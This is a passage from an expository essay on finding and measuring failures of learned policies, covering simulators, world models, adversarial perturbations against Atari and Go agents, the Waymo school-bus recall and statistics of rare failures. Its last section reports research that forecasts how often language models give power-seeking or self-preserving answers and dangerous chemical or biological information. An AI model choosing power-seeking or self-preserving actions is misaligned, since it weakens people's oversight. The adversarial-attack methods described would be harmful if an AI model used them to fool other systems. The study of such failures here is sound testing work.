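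Roughly half of the failures from an ordinary search depended on the simulator. Sorokin and colleagues treat these as problems with the test, but some could be real weaknesses of the driver. Each simulator draws the road and moves the car differently, and a driver that copes with only one version may be relying on details that a real road would not reproduce. A failure in all three simulators is good evidence that no single simulator caused it, but the road may simply be hard.

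Disagreements between simulators can follow a pattern. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler et al., 2026) paired a fast, simple simulator with a slow, detailed one. In the emergency-braking scenario, for example, the simple simulator gives the car the exact position of everything, while the detailed one simulates laser measurements that the car has to interpret. The study tested two driving systems made of separate modules for tasks such as planning and control, not single learned policies.

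The simple simulator can report a crash that does not happen in the detailed one, which wastes search time, or, worse, miss a crash that does. The researchers therefore trained a classifier to predict from a scenario's settings whether the two simulators would agree, and used the simple one only when agreement was likely. This method found 2.1 times as many failures confirmed by the detailed simulator as running every test in the detailed simulator. Choosing between the simulators at random did not give the same benefit, so the classifier must have learned something about where they disagree.

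Testers who check a proposed rule by using it to predict new failures can mistake a flaw in the simulator for a flaw in the driver. If a simulator misrepresents sharp braking, for example, the rule "the car crashes when it has to brake sharply" may predict new failures in that simulator very well, even though the simulator's error causes the crashes. To rule this out, the tester has to check the predictions in a second simulator or on a real vehicle.

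### Simulators that are themselves learned

Engineers increasingly test robots in world models, neural networks that predict what a robot's cameras will show after each action. In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) examined whether policies fail the same way in a world model as in the environment it imitates. Their main tests used five policies, seven world models and 20 tasks for a simulated two-armed robot. They ran each policy 50 times per task in the ordinary simulator and started corresponding runs in the world models.

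Two experts labelled each failure by type and by the stage of the task at which it occurred. A failure counted as a planning failure if the robot went for the wrong object or did things in the wrong order, and as an execution failure if it tried to do the right thing but failed. The researchers also ran everything a second time in the ordinary simulator to see how much the results varied by chance.

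| Measure | Ordinary simulator, run again | Seven world models |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the rates of planning and execution failures | 6.1 percentage points | 15.9 to 33.5 percentage points |
| Correlation with the policies' original success rates | 0.94 | −0.31 to 0.60 |
| Correlation with how often the policies originally failed at each stage | 0.90 | −0.12 to 0.10 |
| Correct about which of two similar scenes is harder | 95% to 100% | 26% to 76% |

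The first column is evidence that the policies' failures are not random. Each policy failed at about the same rate and at much the same stages when retested. But even the world model that best matched the success rates was nearly useless for finding where the policies went wrong.

A world model can also make several policies appear to share a weakness they don't have. When arranging blocks by size, one policy failed while grasping the small block in 66% of its runs and while placing it in 16%. In the world model DreamDojo, the figures were 6% and 46%. All five policies showed the same shift from grasping failures to placing failures. A tester who used only DreamDojo to check whether failures transfer between policies would have concluded that all five had trouble placing the block.

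The last row of the table comes from 60 pairs of similar scenes that differed in an object's position, angle or size. In one pair, a policy picked up a bottle in every run with the bottle turned 60 degrees and in none with it turned 80 degrees. Four world models predicted that the policy would do better at 80 degrees, one predicted no change, and two predicted a drop of only 20 percentage points.

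Across all pairs and models, 95.2% of the predicted changes were smaller than the real ones. This is partly because Zhang and colleagues chose pairs of scenes between which the success rate in the ordinary simulator changed by at least 30 percentage points. A world model that placed an equally sharp change a few degrees away would show little change between those two scenes. Still, a tester searching such a model for failures would look in the wrong place.

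### From recorded failures to named groups

After a search or a period of real use, a tester may have hundreds of recorded failures to sort. Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal (2025) automated the sorting with language models in *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs*.

1. The software takes the video around each failure and keeps only frames that differ noticeably from the last one kept.
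2. A model that reads both images and text describes what happened and suggests a cause.
3. A language model sorts these explanations into groups, each with a name, a description and keywords. It does so several times with differently worded instructions, then merges the results into one list.
4. The language model assigns every failure to the groups that fit it and sets aside any that fit none.

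The researchers applied this to 1,500 dashcam videos of crashes and near misses. The groups included rear-end collisions, failures to give way at junctions, unsafe lane changes, poor visibility and stationary obstacles. They also applied it to collisions of a simulated robot that used a neural network to navigate offices from camera images. Those groups included thin protruding objects, featureless surfaces and gaps that the robot misjudged.

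Gupta and colleagues could compare the method with expert labels only on a third dataset, which contained videos of robots working in kitchens. A language model judged that 76% of the explanations for simulated robots agreed with the experts, but only 57% of those for real robots. Yet the method's final list of groups covered all eight of the experts' categories. A method can therefore produce a complete and sensible list of causes even when it misidentifies the causes of many individual failures.

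The evidence for the car crash groups is that they resemble a US government classification of crashes. Several of the office robot groups match problems that researchers had already identified by hand. The language models' training data may well have included descriptions of both, in which case the models could reproduce familiar categories whether or not these explain the failures.

The dashcam videos also show that crashes can form a coherent group without having a common cause. Humans were driving, presumably a different person in most videos, so no single policy could have caused all the rear-end collisions. One driver may have been looking at a phone and another following too closely. The crashes share a type of traffic situation, and the method would have grouped them the same way if one faulty policy had caused them all.

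The office robot provides better evidence. Gupta and colleagues collected 40,000 extra training samples in places that matched the groups, such as near featureless walls and thin objects. After further training, the robot's failure rate fell from 46% to 18%. With the same number of samples from all over the building, it fell only to 34%. The groups therefore identified places where extra training data was especially useful. But the researchers did not try collecting data wherever the robot had previously crashed, so it's unclear whether the named causes were more useful than a map of past collisions would have been.

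### Waymo cars and stopped school buses

Waymo's driverless taxis provide a comparison from real roads. Ordinary driving, not an adversarial search, revealed the failure below, and the official records do not show that Waymo trained its driver by reinforcement learning.

US states require drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm extended. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, opened an investigation in October 2025 after a media report from Atlanta about a Waymo car. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car approached from a side street and stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and along its other side while students were getting off. The agency thought similar incidents had probably occurred, since Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a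 week.

Waymo recalled the software of 3,067 vehicles in December. According to its account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company had designed its cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including buses. A software release that reached most of the fleet in September changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior. Some cars that had stopped for a school bus then calculated that they might be in its way and drove on. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

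If this account is right, the flaw was systematic. Getting out of a bus's way is usually sensible, but the software applied that rule where the law requires a car to wait. Someone who knew about the rule and the new predictions could have described the dangerous situations in advance. The number of cars involved adds little evidence because they all ran the same software, which makes the 19 violations more like repeated runs of one policy than failures of independent policies.

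Waymo installed a fix between November 5 and November 17. In a letter in NHTSA's files, the Austin school district counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, five of them after Waymo wrote on November 5 that it had updated the software. Some of the cars in those five violations may not yet have received the update. But violations continued after the recall, and Education Week (2026) reported that the district had documented 23 by late January.

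At least one of the later incidents had a different immediate cause. The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes it. On January 12, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus and sent a question to a human assistant in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the bus. A taxonomy based on video from the street would probably have grouped this incident with the earlier ones.

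Five other vehicles also passed the bus, three travelling in the same direction as the bus and two, like the Waymo car, in the opposite direction. Many human drivers evidently fail in this situation too, so its difficulty may explain some of the incidents. The two causes may also be related, since the car would not have needed to ask if it had confidently recognised the signals. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

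In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the fix had worked. Most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said it had updated every car, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citations since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026). This suggests an improvement, but schools close for the summer, and some violations don't lead to a citation, as with the first incident that Waymo later traced to the flaw.

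## What is the case that failures are scattered through the input space?

Rings of stones in Go and stopped school buses became well-known failures because people could find a rule behind them. Failures without a rule get less attention, and a policy may have far more of them. On this view, a policy's errors are spread thinly through the whole input space. Random tests almost never hit one, but a search can find one close to any input it starts from. Each error found reveals little about the policy's general rules, and training on it removes only one of an enormous number.

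The scattered failures in small control tasks fit this view, and so do the early Go adversaries' wins that followed no recognisable strategy. But the main argument comes from the geometry of spaces with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Researchers developed it for image classifiers, which are networks that name the object in a picture. In that work, an adversarial example is an input that someone has altered very slightly to cause an error.

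### Why an error can be close to every input

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, so it is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. If each number is on a scale from 0 to 1 and we add random noise to it with a standard deviation σ of 0.1, the noisy image typically ends up σ√3,072 ≈ 5.54 from the original. But this movement is spread over all the dimensions, so the image typically moves only about 0.1 in any one direction.

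Now suppose that all the classifier's errors lie beyond a flat boundary at distance d from the original image. A noisy image becomes an error only if it moves farther than d in the direction of the boundary, so

error rate = 1 − Φ(d/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, work out the case of a 1% error rate, which puts the nearest error at a distance of only 0.23. The same formula gives the other rows below.

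| Error rate in noise | Distance to the nearest error | How many times farther a typical noisy image is |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.23 | 24 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.48 | 12 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.60 | 9 |

Making errors ten million times rarer therefore moves the nearest error less than three times as far away. In three dimensions, the 1% case would not be surprising, because a typical noisy point would lie 0.17 away, closer than the nearest error.

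*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018), also known as *Adversarial Spheres*, tested the idea on an artificial task. A network had to tell whether a point lay on a sphere of radius 1 or on a surrounding sphere of radius 1.3, both in 500 dimensions. The trained network made no errors on 20 million random points. Yet a search that could move only along the surface found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

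Almost all of a high-dimensional sphere lies near its equator, whichever point one picks as the pole. In 500 dimensions, a random point's height above the equator is typically about 1/√500, or 0.045. If the errors form a cap around the pole that covers 1% of the surface, the cap's edge is at a height of only 2.33/√500 ≈ 0.10, so most points are close to it. No other arrangement of the same area keeps errors farther from the average point. Every classifier with a 1% error rate therefore has errors about this close, or closer, to a typical input.

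### Close to everything, but not scattered

This argument does not establish that errors are scattered, because the flat boundary and the cap each enclose a single connected failure region. A tester who starts from many different inputs will find errors far apart in the same region and may mistake them for separate accidents.

Trained networks often seem to resemble this picture. Gilmer and colleagues could measure both the error rate and the distance to errors in the spheres task, and they found errors nearly as far from typical points as the theory allows. Scattering the same errors widely would generally have brought them closer. Ford and colleagues found that the flat-boundary formula also predicted distances fairly well for several image classifiers. In one example, a network misclassified 0.1% of noisy copies of a panda photo as a miniature poodle. The formula predicted an error at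 a distance of 0.246, and an attack aimed at "poodle" found one at 0.189. On a two-dimensional slice through the space of images, the attack's error and an error from random noise lay in the same connected region. But an attack allowed to target any class found a different error only 0.024 away, so the picture is incomplete.

One network in the spheres task was simple enough to write as a formula. It adds 500 squared coordinates, each multiplied by a learned coefficient, and compares the total with 1. It makes no errors if every coefficient lies between 0.59 and 1. After training on a million examples, well over half the coefficients were outside this range, but for typical points the deviations cancelled out, and 20 million random tests found no errors. Someone who knew the coefficients could predict failures, for example at points on the inner sphere that lie mostly along a direction whose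 coefficient is above 1. The flaw is systematic, even though a few failures would not have been enough to identify it. With unlimited training data, the same network learned coefficients that cause no errors.

Geometry also leaves much of the problem in real images unexplained. For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors covering 1% of the images at an average distance of 6.59. An actual network with a 0.7% error rate had errors about five times closer, at a distance of 1.3. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that the sphere argument probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

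A newer explanation is based on the shape of the region of inputs that a network assigns to each class. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, started from random noise and altered it until a classifier was at least 90% confident that it showed a cat, for example. These images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, compared with roughly 10 to 20 for real photos of one class. If the network's "cat" region extends in almost every direction, it will pass close to almost every photo of something else. Across 18 networks, those whose regions had fewer dimensions were harder to fool. The dimension count measures how widely the samples spread and can't show whether they form one connected region, but the pattern holds for whole classes, which is hard to explain if the failures are unrelated accidents.

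### Small changes to what a policy observes

Policies that act on images have the same weakness. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017), Huang, Papernot and colleagues trained policies on four Atari games with three algorithms, then altered the screen images the policies received without changing the game itself.

Each policy's input is four frames of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 brightness values between 0 and 1. The attack raises or lowers every value by the same small amount ε, in whichever direction makes the policy's preferred action less likely. Suppose, for simplicity, that an action's score is a sum in which every value has a weight of 1 or −1. The attack's changes then all push the score the same way and shift it by 28,224ε. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and shift it by about √28,224 × ε, or 168ε, so the attack is about 168 times as powerful.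 In line with this, *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (2017) reports that directed changes were orders of magnitude more effective than random noise against a policy playing Pong.

In many of the tests by Huang, Papernot and colleagues, perturbing the input by an ε of only 0.001 cut the policy's score by at least half. Perturbations calculated for one policy also harmed separately trained policies, though less, and the harm was smaller still when the other policy had learned with a different algorithm. The policies seem to share only part of the weakness.

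When the attack could instead change a few pixels by a large amount, the most effective change in one Pong example was to add a fake ball below the real one, which made the policy miss the real ball. The failure is easy to understand, and it is weak evidence that the policy has learned a wrong rule about where to move.

#### Two extra stones in Go

A Go board has no brightness values to adjust, so Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, altered positions from recorded games by adding one stone, or one of each colour, where it should make no difference. They used KataGo with 800 visits to check that each added stone was worth no more than a pass and that the original best move was still good. The attack succeeded if the program under test then chose a move that cut its chance of winning by at least 50 percentage points.

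With two extra stones, the search succeeded in 92% to 97% of games against four Go programs playing without search. Against KataGo with 50 visits, it succeeded in 68% of 19 games, according to the detailed results (the paper's summary gives 58%). In 90 of 100 examples, three amateur players quickly agreed that the extra stones were meaningless. They also recognised all the mistakes by programs without search and 70% of those by programs with search.

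These percentages count games with at least one blunder. Each game had about 600,000 possible altered positions on average, and the search ran KataGo's network on about 128,000 of them. Failures may therefore be very rare among the altered positions even though almost every game has one nearby, much as in the geometric argument.

But many of these failures share a cause. Lan and colleagues noticed that the programs relied too heavily on the most recent move, which they receive as part of their input. An extra stone replaces the last real move in that input, so the network may overlook the fight that move belonged to. When the researchers averaged KataGo's output with its output for the same board with the latest moves reordered, the attack's success rate fell from 84% to 58% with one extra stone and from 100% to 89% with two. So blunders in unrelated positions, caused by stones in unrelated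 places, came partly from one misgeneralised heuristic. Most of the failures remained after this change, so they must have other causes as well.

### Would such inputs ever arise?

These inputs may never occur in normal use. Ordinary images store brightness in steps of about 0.004, so an alteration of 0.001 disappears when someone saves the picture. The attacker would have to change the numbers after they leave the camera or the game and before they reach the policy. Random noise of the same size does little harm, and nothing in the game changes 28,224 values in exactly the wrong directions.

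The Go positions are legal, but Lan and colleagues acknowledge that they could not steer a program into them. The program itself would have to waste a turn to get from the original position to the altered one with the same player to move. The cyclic adversary does lead KataGo into positions it misjudges, but it uses rings rather than stray stones.

This objection is strong if the question is how often a policy will fail by accident. It is weaker if someone may tamper with the input. It also doesn't settle whether the failures are systematic, because a wrong rule can cause failures across a whole class of inputs even if none of those inputs ever occurs in practice.

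### Patterns that people do not notice

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) makes the best-known argument that adversarial examples are systematic. It proposes that images contain "non-robust features", patterns that really help predict the class but that people don't notice and a tiny change can reverse. Training only for accuracy doesn't penalize a network for using these patterns. The researchers tested the idea in three steps.

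1. They took photos from CIFAR-10, a collection with ten classes, and altered each one slightly so that a trained network assigned it to a chosen wrong class.
2. They relabelled each photo with that wrong class. To a person, a photo of a dog might now carry the label "cat", and the whole collection would look mislabelled.
3. They trained a new network on this collection and tested it on ordinary photos with correct labels.

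The second network was right 63.3% of the time when the wrong labels were chosen at random, and 43.7% when every photo of one class received the same wrong label, compared with 10% for guessing. If the alterations had exploited only quirks of the first network, the second network could not have learned anything from them about real photos.

Part of the result has a simpler explanation. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) found that the alterations also add faint traces of features people can see, and that these traces explain at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy in a version with random wrong classes. They can't easily explain the 43.7% result, because the visible features in that experiment pointed to the original class, so a network that relied on them would have misclassified ordinary photos.

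Nakkiran (2019) posed a more serious challenge in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, searching for alterations that fool one network but not ten others. The search succeeded 98.6% of the time, and the altered images fooled a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for a standard attack. A network trained on these images, with the wrong labels, was right about ordinary photos only 2.5% of the time. Errors that networks share and errors specific to one network therefore exist near the same photos, and Nakkiran writes that which kind a tester finds "depends on how you find them". Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed that non-robust features cause every adversarial example.

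Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, estimated how common each kind is. They attacked one network and checked whether the altered image also changed the outputs of four others that differed only in their random starting weights. If those outputs barely changed, they counted the error as a "bug" of the first network. Bugs made up 51.4% of successful attacks when the attack could change each colour value by at most 1 part in 255, 32.3% at 3 parts, 10.4% at 5 and 0.1% at 8.

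An error that doesn't transfer to other networks isn't necessarily an isolated quirk, but a second test supports the view that such errors are. Crawford and colleagues altered images to fool only one network, then randomly flipped, cropped, rotated and recoloured them. About 86% returned to the correct class, whereas images from a standard attack kept their wrong class 95% of the time.

#### Could anyone learn to read these patterns?

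*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many non-robust features respond to small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. If so, the failures might make sense once someone identified the part.

Another explanation is that adversarial failures come from how networks store information. Networks can represent more features than they have neurons by letting features share neurons, which is called superposition. The features then interfere with one another, so an attacker can activate one by slightly changing several that share its neurons. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) concludes from experiments on toy models and an image classifier that superposition is at least one cause of adversarial examples. Such failures would have a common mechanism, but a tester might have to look inside the network to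 predict them.

### One pattern that works in several games

All of this evidence about hidden features comes from image classification. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs*, Korkmaz (2021) looked for similar features in policies that play Atari games. (An MDP is the standard mathematical model of a task in reinforcement learning.) Korkmaz calculated a harmful alteration for one randomly chosen frame, then added it to every frame of a different episode, or of a different game with its own policy. The control was random noise of the same size.

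In the table, 0% means the policy scored as usual, and 100% means it scored as badly as if it had always chosen the worst action. Korkmaz calculated the alterations with two standard methods, and method A concentrates the change in fewer pixels.

| Game | Random noise | From another episode (A) | From another game (A) | From another game (B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 8% | 76% | 50% | 2% |
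| RoadRunner | 3% | 96% | 82% | 92% |
| JamesBond | 4% | 61% | 91% | 30% |
| CrazyClimber | 5% | 98% | 99% | 4% |
| TimePilot | 3% | 52% | 31% | 2% |
| Pong | 5% | 100% | 95% | 97% |

The results within a game are strong evidence against isolated quirks, at least for method A. An alteration that exploited a quirk of one frame should do no more harm in other frames than noise does. In JamesBond, the alteration pushed many different choices towards a single action, which kept the agent from jumping far enough to clear obstacles. Alterations calculated on ordinary policies also harmed adversarially trained ones, which lost 40% in RoadRunner, 76% in BankHeist and 100% in Pong, compared with 6% or less from noise.

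The evidence across games is more mixed, since alterations from method B had almost no effect in three of the six. Korkmaz concludes that the games themselves share non-robust features. But the policies also process images similarly and mostly learned with closely related algorithms, which could make them sensitive to the same patterns whatever the games contain. To separate these explanations, someone would have to remove the suspected features from the games and train new policies.

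A later paper, *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), interprets the shared directions as a sign that policies learn an approximately linear structure. This would fit the flat boundary in the geometric argument. If all errors lie beyond one flat boundary, moving any input in the same direction brings it closer to them. A single flaw could then produce an error close to every input, which is the observation that seemed to show errors are scattered.

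### Systematic without being interpretable

A failure is interpretable if a person can say in words what goes wrong, and a systematic failure need not be. KataGo's trouble with rings is both systematic and interpretable. The alteration that ruins many frames of RoadRunner is systematic, because a tester can predict that adding it to new frames will do harm, but nobody can say what the policy is responding to. The parking policy's clipped bumper is easy to explain but doesn't help predict other failures. Testers who look only for flaws they can put into words will therefore mistake some systematic flaws for quirks.

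Whether a search finds systematic flaws or isolated quirks depends strongly on what it can change. An attack on observations can adjust thousands of numbers independently, so it can exploit patterns that mean nothing to a person. If the changes must be extremely small, as in the tests by Crawford and colleagues, many of the resulting errors are specific to one network. Larger changes mostly exploit patterns that other networks share.

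A search over whole configurations usually varies far fewer settings, and each has a physical meaning, such as a starting speed or the position of a wall. A person can therefore picture the failures it finds and often guess a rule that explains them, though the guess may be wrong.

A trained opponent has to cause the failure repeatedly through legal moves, which favours failures it can reach in many ways. If reaching one exact position requires ten particular replies from the victim, each with a probability of 80%, the opponent will get there in only about 11% of games (0.8¹⁰). A ring of stones can form in many ways, so the opponent can adapt when the victim does something unexpected. Failures found this way are usually repeatable, but they may not be interpretable. For example, nobody knows which movements make the simulated runner fall over.

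Trained opponents would therefore tend to find systematic flaws even in a policy whose failures were mostly quirks. They keep beating KataGo with rings, which shows that it has at least one broad flaw, but it could still have many scattered ones. The blunders that remained after Lan and colleagues' repair may include many of these scattered flaws.

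## How far can an average score be trusted under each answer?

A policy that fails once in 10,000 trials has a 90% chance of completing 1,000 trials without a failure. A longer test can put an upper limit on its failure rate under the test conditions. The kind of failure that remains, systematic or isolated, determines whether that limit still holds when conditions change, an opponent attacks the policy, or a company runs thousands of copies.

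### What random tests can rule out

Suppose a policy passes n independent random tests, and the tester wants to be 95% confident that its failure rate is below e. If the true rate were exactly e, the policy would pass one test with probability 1 − e and all n tests with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. The tester can rule out e, and every higher rate, once this probability is no more than 5%:

(1 − e)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − e).

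The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − e) is very close to −e when e is small. This gives

n ≈ 3/e,

which statisticians call the rule of three. Showing that a policy fails less than once in 10,000 trials therefore takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. If its true rate is exactly one in 10,000, a tester who stops after 10,000 trials still has a 37% chance of having seen no failure.

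A policy that only just meets the standard will almost always fail this test. To have a 95% chance of passing 30,000 trials in a row, a policy must fail no more than about once in 585,000 trials, a failure rate 58 times lower than the test would establish.

The humanoid agent fails once in 110,000 episodes, so a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure would take about 330,000 random episodes, more than its whole training run. Uesato and colleagues also imagine a car company for which one accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. By the rule of three, the company would have to drive 300 million miles without an accident to be 95% confident that its cars do more good than harm.

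Random testing is also a poor way to choose between reliable policies. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of a humanoid agent, saved at different points in training. Random testing found no failures in 36 of them, so it could not distinguish between those 36. Using their failure predictor, they found a version more than three times as reliable. Although average reward usually rises fairly steadily during training, reliability did not, so the last version would have been a poor choice.

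An average score can look stable before the tester has seen the rare failures that affect it most. Suppose each success earns 1 point and each failure loses a million. With one failure in 10,000 episodes, the true average is about −99. A tester who runs 1,000 episodes has about a 90% chance of seeing only successes and reporting an average of exactly 1.

### The same score in different use

The rule of three doesn't depend on how the failures are arranged. In the unit-square example, one policy has all its failures in a single block (case A) and the other has them in 1,000 separate specks (case B). Both fail on one configuration in 10,000, and random testing would take the same number of trials for each. But the two policies perform very differently once the configurations they face in use differ from those in the tests.

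| Situation | Failure rate in case A | Failure rate in case B |
|---|---|---|
| Configurations come from the whole square, as in testing | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Use shifts to a region of area 0.01 that contains the block | 1% | About 0.01% |
| An opponent aims at a known failure and misses by up to 0.001 in each direction | 100% | 2.5% |
| Use is as in testing, after a complete repair of one found failure | 0% | 0.00999% |

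#### A shift in use

The new region measures 0.1 by 0.1. In case A, the block fills a hundredth of it, so failures become 100 times as common. A region of this size also contains about ten of the 1,000 specks, but they fill the same share of it as all 1,000 fill of the whole square, so failures become no more common.

The shift could just as well have reduced failures. If we divide the square into 100 equal regions, with the block inside one of them, the policy in case A never fails in the other 99. A tester who knows which region use will move to can test that region in advance. In case A, if the region contains the block, 300 random configurations from it have a 95% chance of revealing a failure. In case B, the tester would still need about 30,000 for the same chance.

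We can also limit the damage without knowing where the failures lie. Write p(x) for the density of configurations in testing, p′(x) for their density in later use and f(x) for the chance of failure, as before. If no configuration becomes more than M times as common, then

new failure rate = ∫ f(x) p′(x) dx ≤ M ∫ f(x) p(x) dx.

In the example, M is 100, and case A reaches the limit. To allow for any such shift, a tester must therefore run M times as many tests. Showing that the failure rate would stay below one in 10,000 after a hundredfold shift would take about 3 million tests without a failure.

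#### An opponent

No such limit exists against an opponent, who can choose one bad configuration every time. The risk then depends on how precisely the opponent can steer the policy. An opponent whose aim is accurate to within 0.001 in each direction always hits the block by aiming at its middle, but hits a speck only once in 40 attempts because it is so small.

This gives some protection in case B, but not much against a patient opponent, who has a 92% chance of at least one hit after 100 independent attempts. An opponent with perfect control needs only one isolated failure to exploit.

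The ring attack in Go resembles case A. Large rings whose safety is in doubt are very rare in natural games. An adversary that could create them won most of its games against KataGo, though nothing in KataGo's results in ordinary play indicated this weakness.

#### A repair

In case A, a tester who finds one failure and corrects the rule behind the whole block removes all the risk, while the same work in case B removes one of the 1,000 specks. A tester who repairs every speck found by random testing would need about 7 million tests to halve the failure rate, because each repair makes the next failure harder to find.

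The figure for case A assumes a complete repair, which KataGo's training on rings did not achieve. To be cautious, a tester who does not know how the failures are arranged should therefore assume they form a block when estimating what a shift or an opponent could do, but assume they are specks when estimating how much a repair has achieved.

### When many copies fail together

Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of the same policy in cars or robots, and the policy fails on one configuration in 10,000. If each copy faces its own random configuration in every round, there is about a 10% chance per round that at least one fails, and practically no chance that many do. If all the copies face the same random configuration, they all fail in about one round in 10,000 and all succeed in the rest. Both cases average 0.1 failures per round, so an average score cannot distinguish them.

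(The second situation assumes that the outcome depends only on the configuration. If it also depends on chance, some copies may succeed where others fail.)

Copies rarely meet exactly the same conditions, so whether they fail together depends on the kind of failure. A snowstorm might put every car in a city in a similar situation, with small differences from street to street. Suppose one copy fails and the others face configurations that differ from its own by 0.001. As with a single copy moved by that distance, about 88% of them fail in case A and none in case B. Simultaneous failures are therefore mainly a risk with systematic flaws, although an isolated quirk can cause them if the inputs are identical.

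The same problem affects backups. If a second copy of the policy takes over after the first fails and receives the same input, it will fail too. A backup that failed independently would reduce joint failures to one in 100 million, but separately trained policies do not necessarily fail independently. In the Atari games described earlier, between 24% and 88% of other policies failed on configurations where one policy had failed. Even at 24%, the two policies would fail together about once in 42,000 trials.

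### When is an average score enough?

An average score over enough random tests is a sound basis for using a policy if later use resembles the tests, nobody has a reason to search for failures, and neither one failure nor many copies failing at once would do serious harm. Under these conditions, it makes little difference whether the remaining failures are systematic or isolated.

If one of these conditions does not hold and the flaw is systematic, the tester has to describe the situations in which the policy fails, so that the operator can keep the policy out of them or hand them to a person or another system. The tester also has to check each proposed new use against this description and search for failures again after each repair.

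Isolated quirks have no such description, so the operator needs protection that doesn't depend on knowing where the failures are. If the first failure does no lasting damage, the operator can try again from a slightly different configuration, which works in case B but usually not in case A. The operator can also use a backup with different weaknesses and limit how much harm one mistake can do. More random testing also helps, since it measures the total risk from quirks even though it cannot locate them all.

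#### Does a rare flaw matter if nobody looks for it?

One could object that this gives too much weight to failures that only a search would find. A warehouse robot may work for years among the same shelves, with no opponent. A wrong rule about a shelf arrangement that never occurs does no harm there. If the robot fails once in 10,000 trips and a failure means picking up a dropped box, its owner can learn nearly everything that matters from the average score.

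Likewise, a player who uses KataGo to review ordinary games loses very little from its trouble with rings.

I think this objection is right for uses like these, but it depends on facts outside the test results. The warehouse may change its shelves. Someone may publish an attack, as happened with KataGo, and others can then copy it even though the program's average score has not changed. Heavy use can also make a rare failure frequent. A policy that fails once in 10,000 runs will fail about 100 times a day if it runs a million times a day.

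### Forecasting rare failures of language models

Language-model agents are harder to test by random sampling. Their configurations include a written request, files, websites, tools and sometimes other agents, and nobody can specify the distribution of future requests. The same request can also produce a good answer one time and a bad one the next.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) got more information from a small test by estimating how likely each query was to produce a bad answer. They either asked the model the same question many times or calculated the probability of a particular answer directly. A query with a 1% chance of producing a bad answer will usually pass a single test, but that 1% is a warning that other queries may be worse.

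Their method forecasts the risk of the worst query in a larger set.

1. For each query, they convert the probability p of a bad answer into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
2. Let Q(n) be the score that only one query in n reaches. Under fairly general conditions, the upper end of the scores approximately follows a straight line, log(1/n) = aQ(n) + b.
3. They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the small test, extend the line to a larger n and convert the result back into a probability.

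For example, suppose the worst query in 100 has a score of −2 (a 0.06% chance of a bad answer) and the worst in 1,000 has a score of −1.5 (a 1.1% chance). The line then rises by 0.5 for every tenfold increase. It predicts a chance of about 7% for the worst query in 10,000 and 19% for the worst in 100,000.

Jones and colleagues used 900 requests for dangerous chemical and biological information to forecast the worst risk among 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true figure in 86% of cases. They also forecast how often different instructions would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. Their forecasts of the worst-case probability were off by an average of 5 percentage points.

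The method works only if a small test that misses the failures still shows signs of them. In the unit-square example, every configuration either always fails or never does, so such a test contains only zeros and there is no line to extend. A language model with a flaw that only an exact phrase can trigger might behave the same way.

Jones and colleagues also show that the worst query isn't always the main danger. If pᵢ is the chance of a bad answer to query i, the chance of at least one bad answer to n queries is

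1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

If each of 10,000 queries has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%, although no single query is likely to cause one. Removing the worst query would then barely reduce the overall risk, as in case B.

In these experiments, a language model wrote the harmful requests but did not use the results to improve them, so the experiments were not adversarial searches in the full sense. The researchers grouped failures by substance and behaviour, not by cause. They also did not study what happens when the kinds of request change or an attacker adapts, so their forecasts apply to larger tests only if the conditions stay the same.

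### Agents under changed conditions

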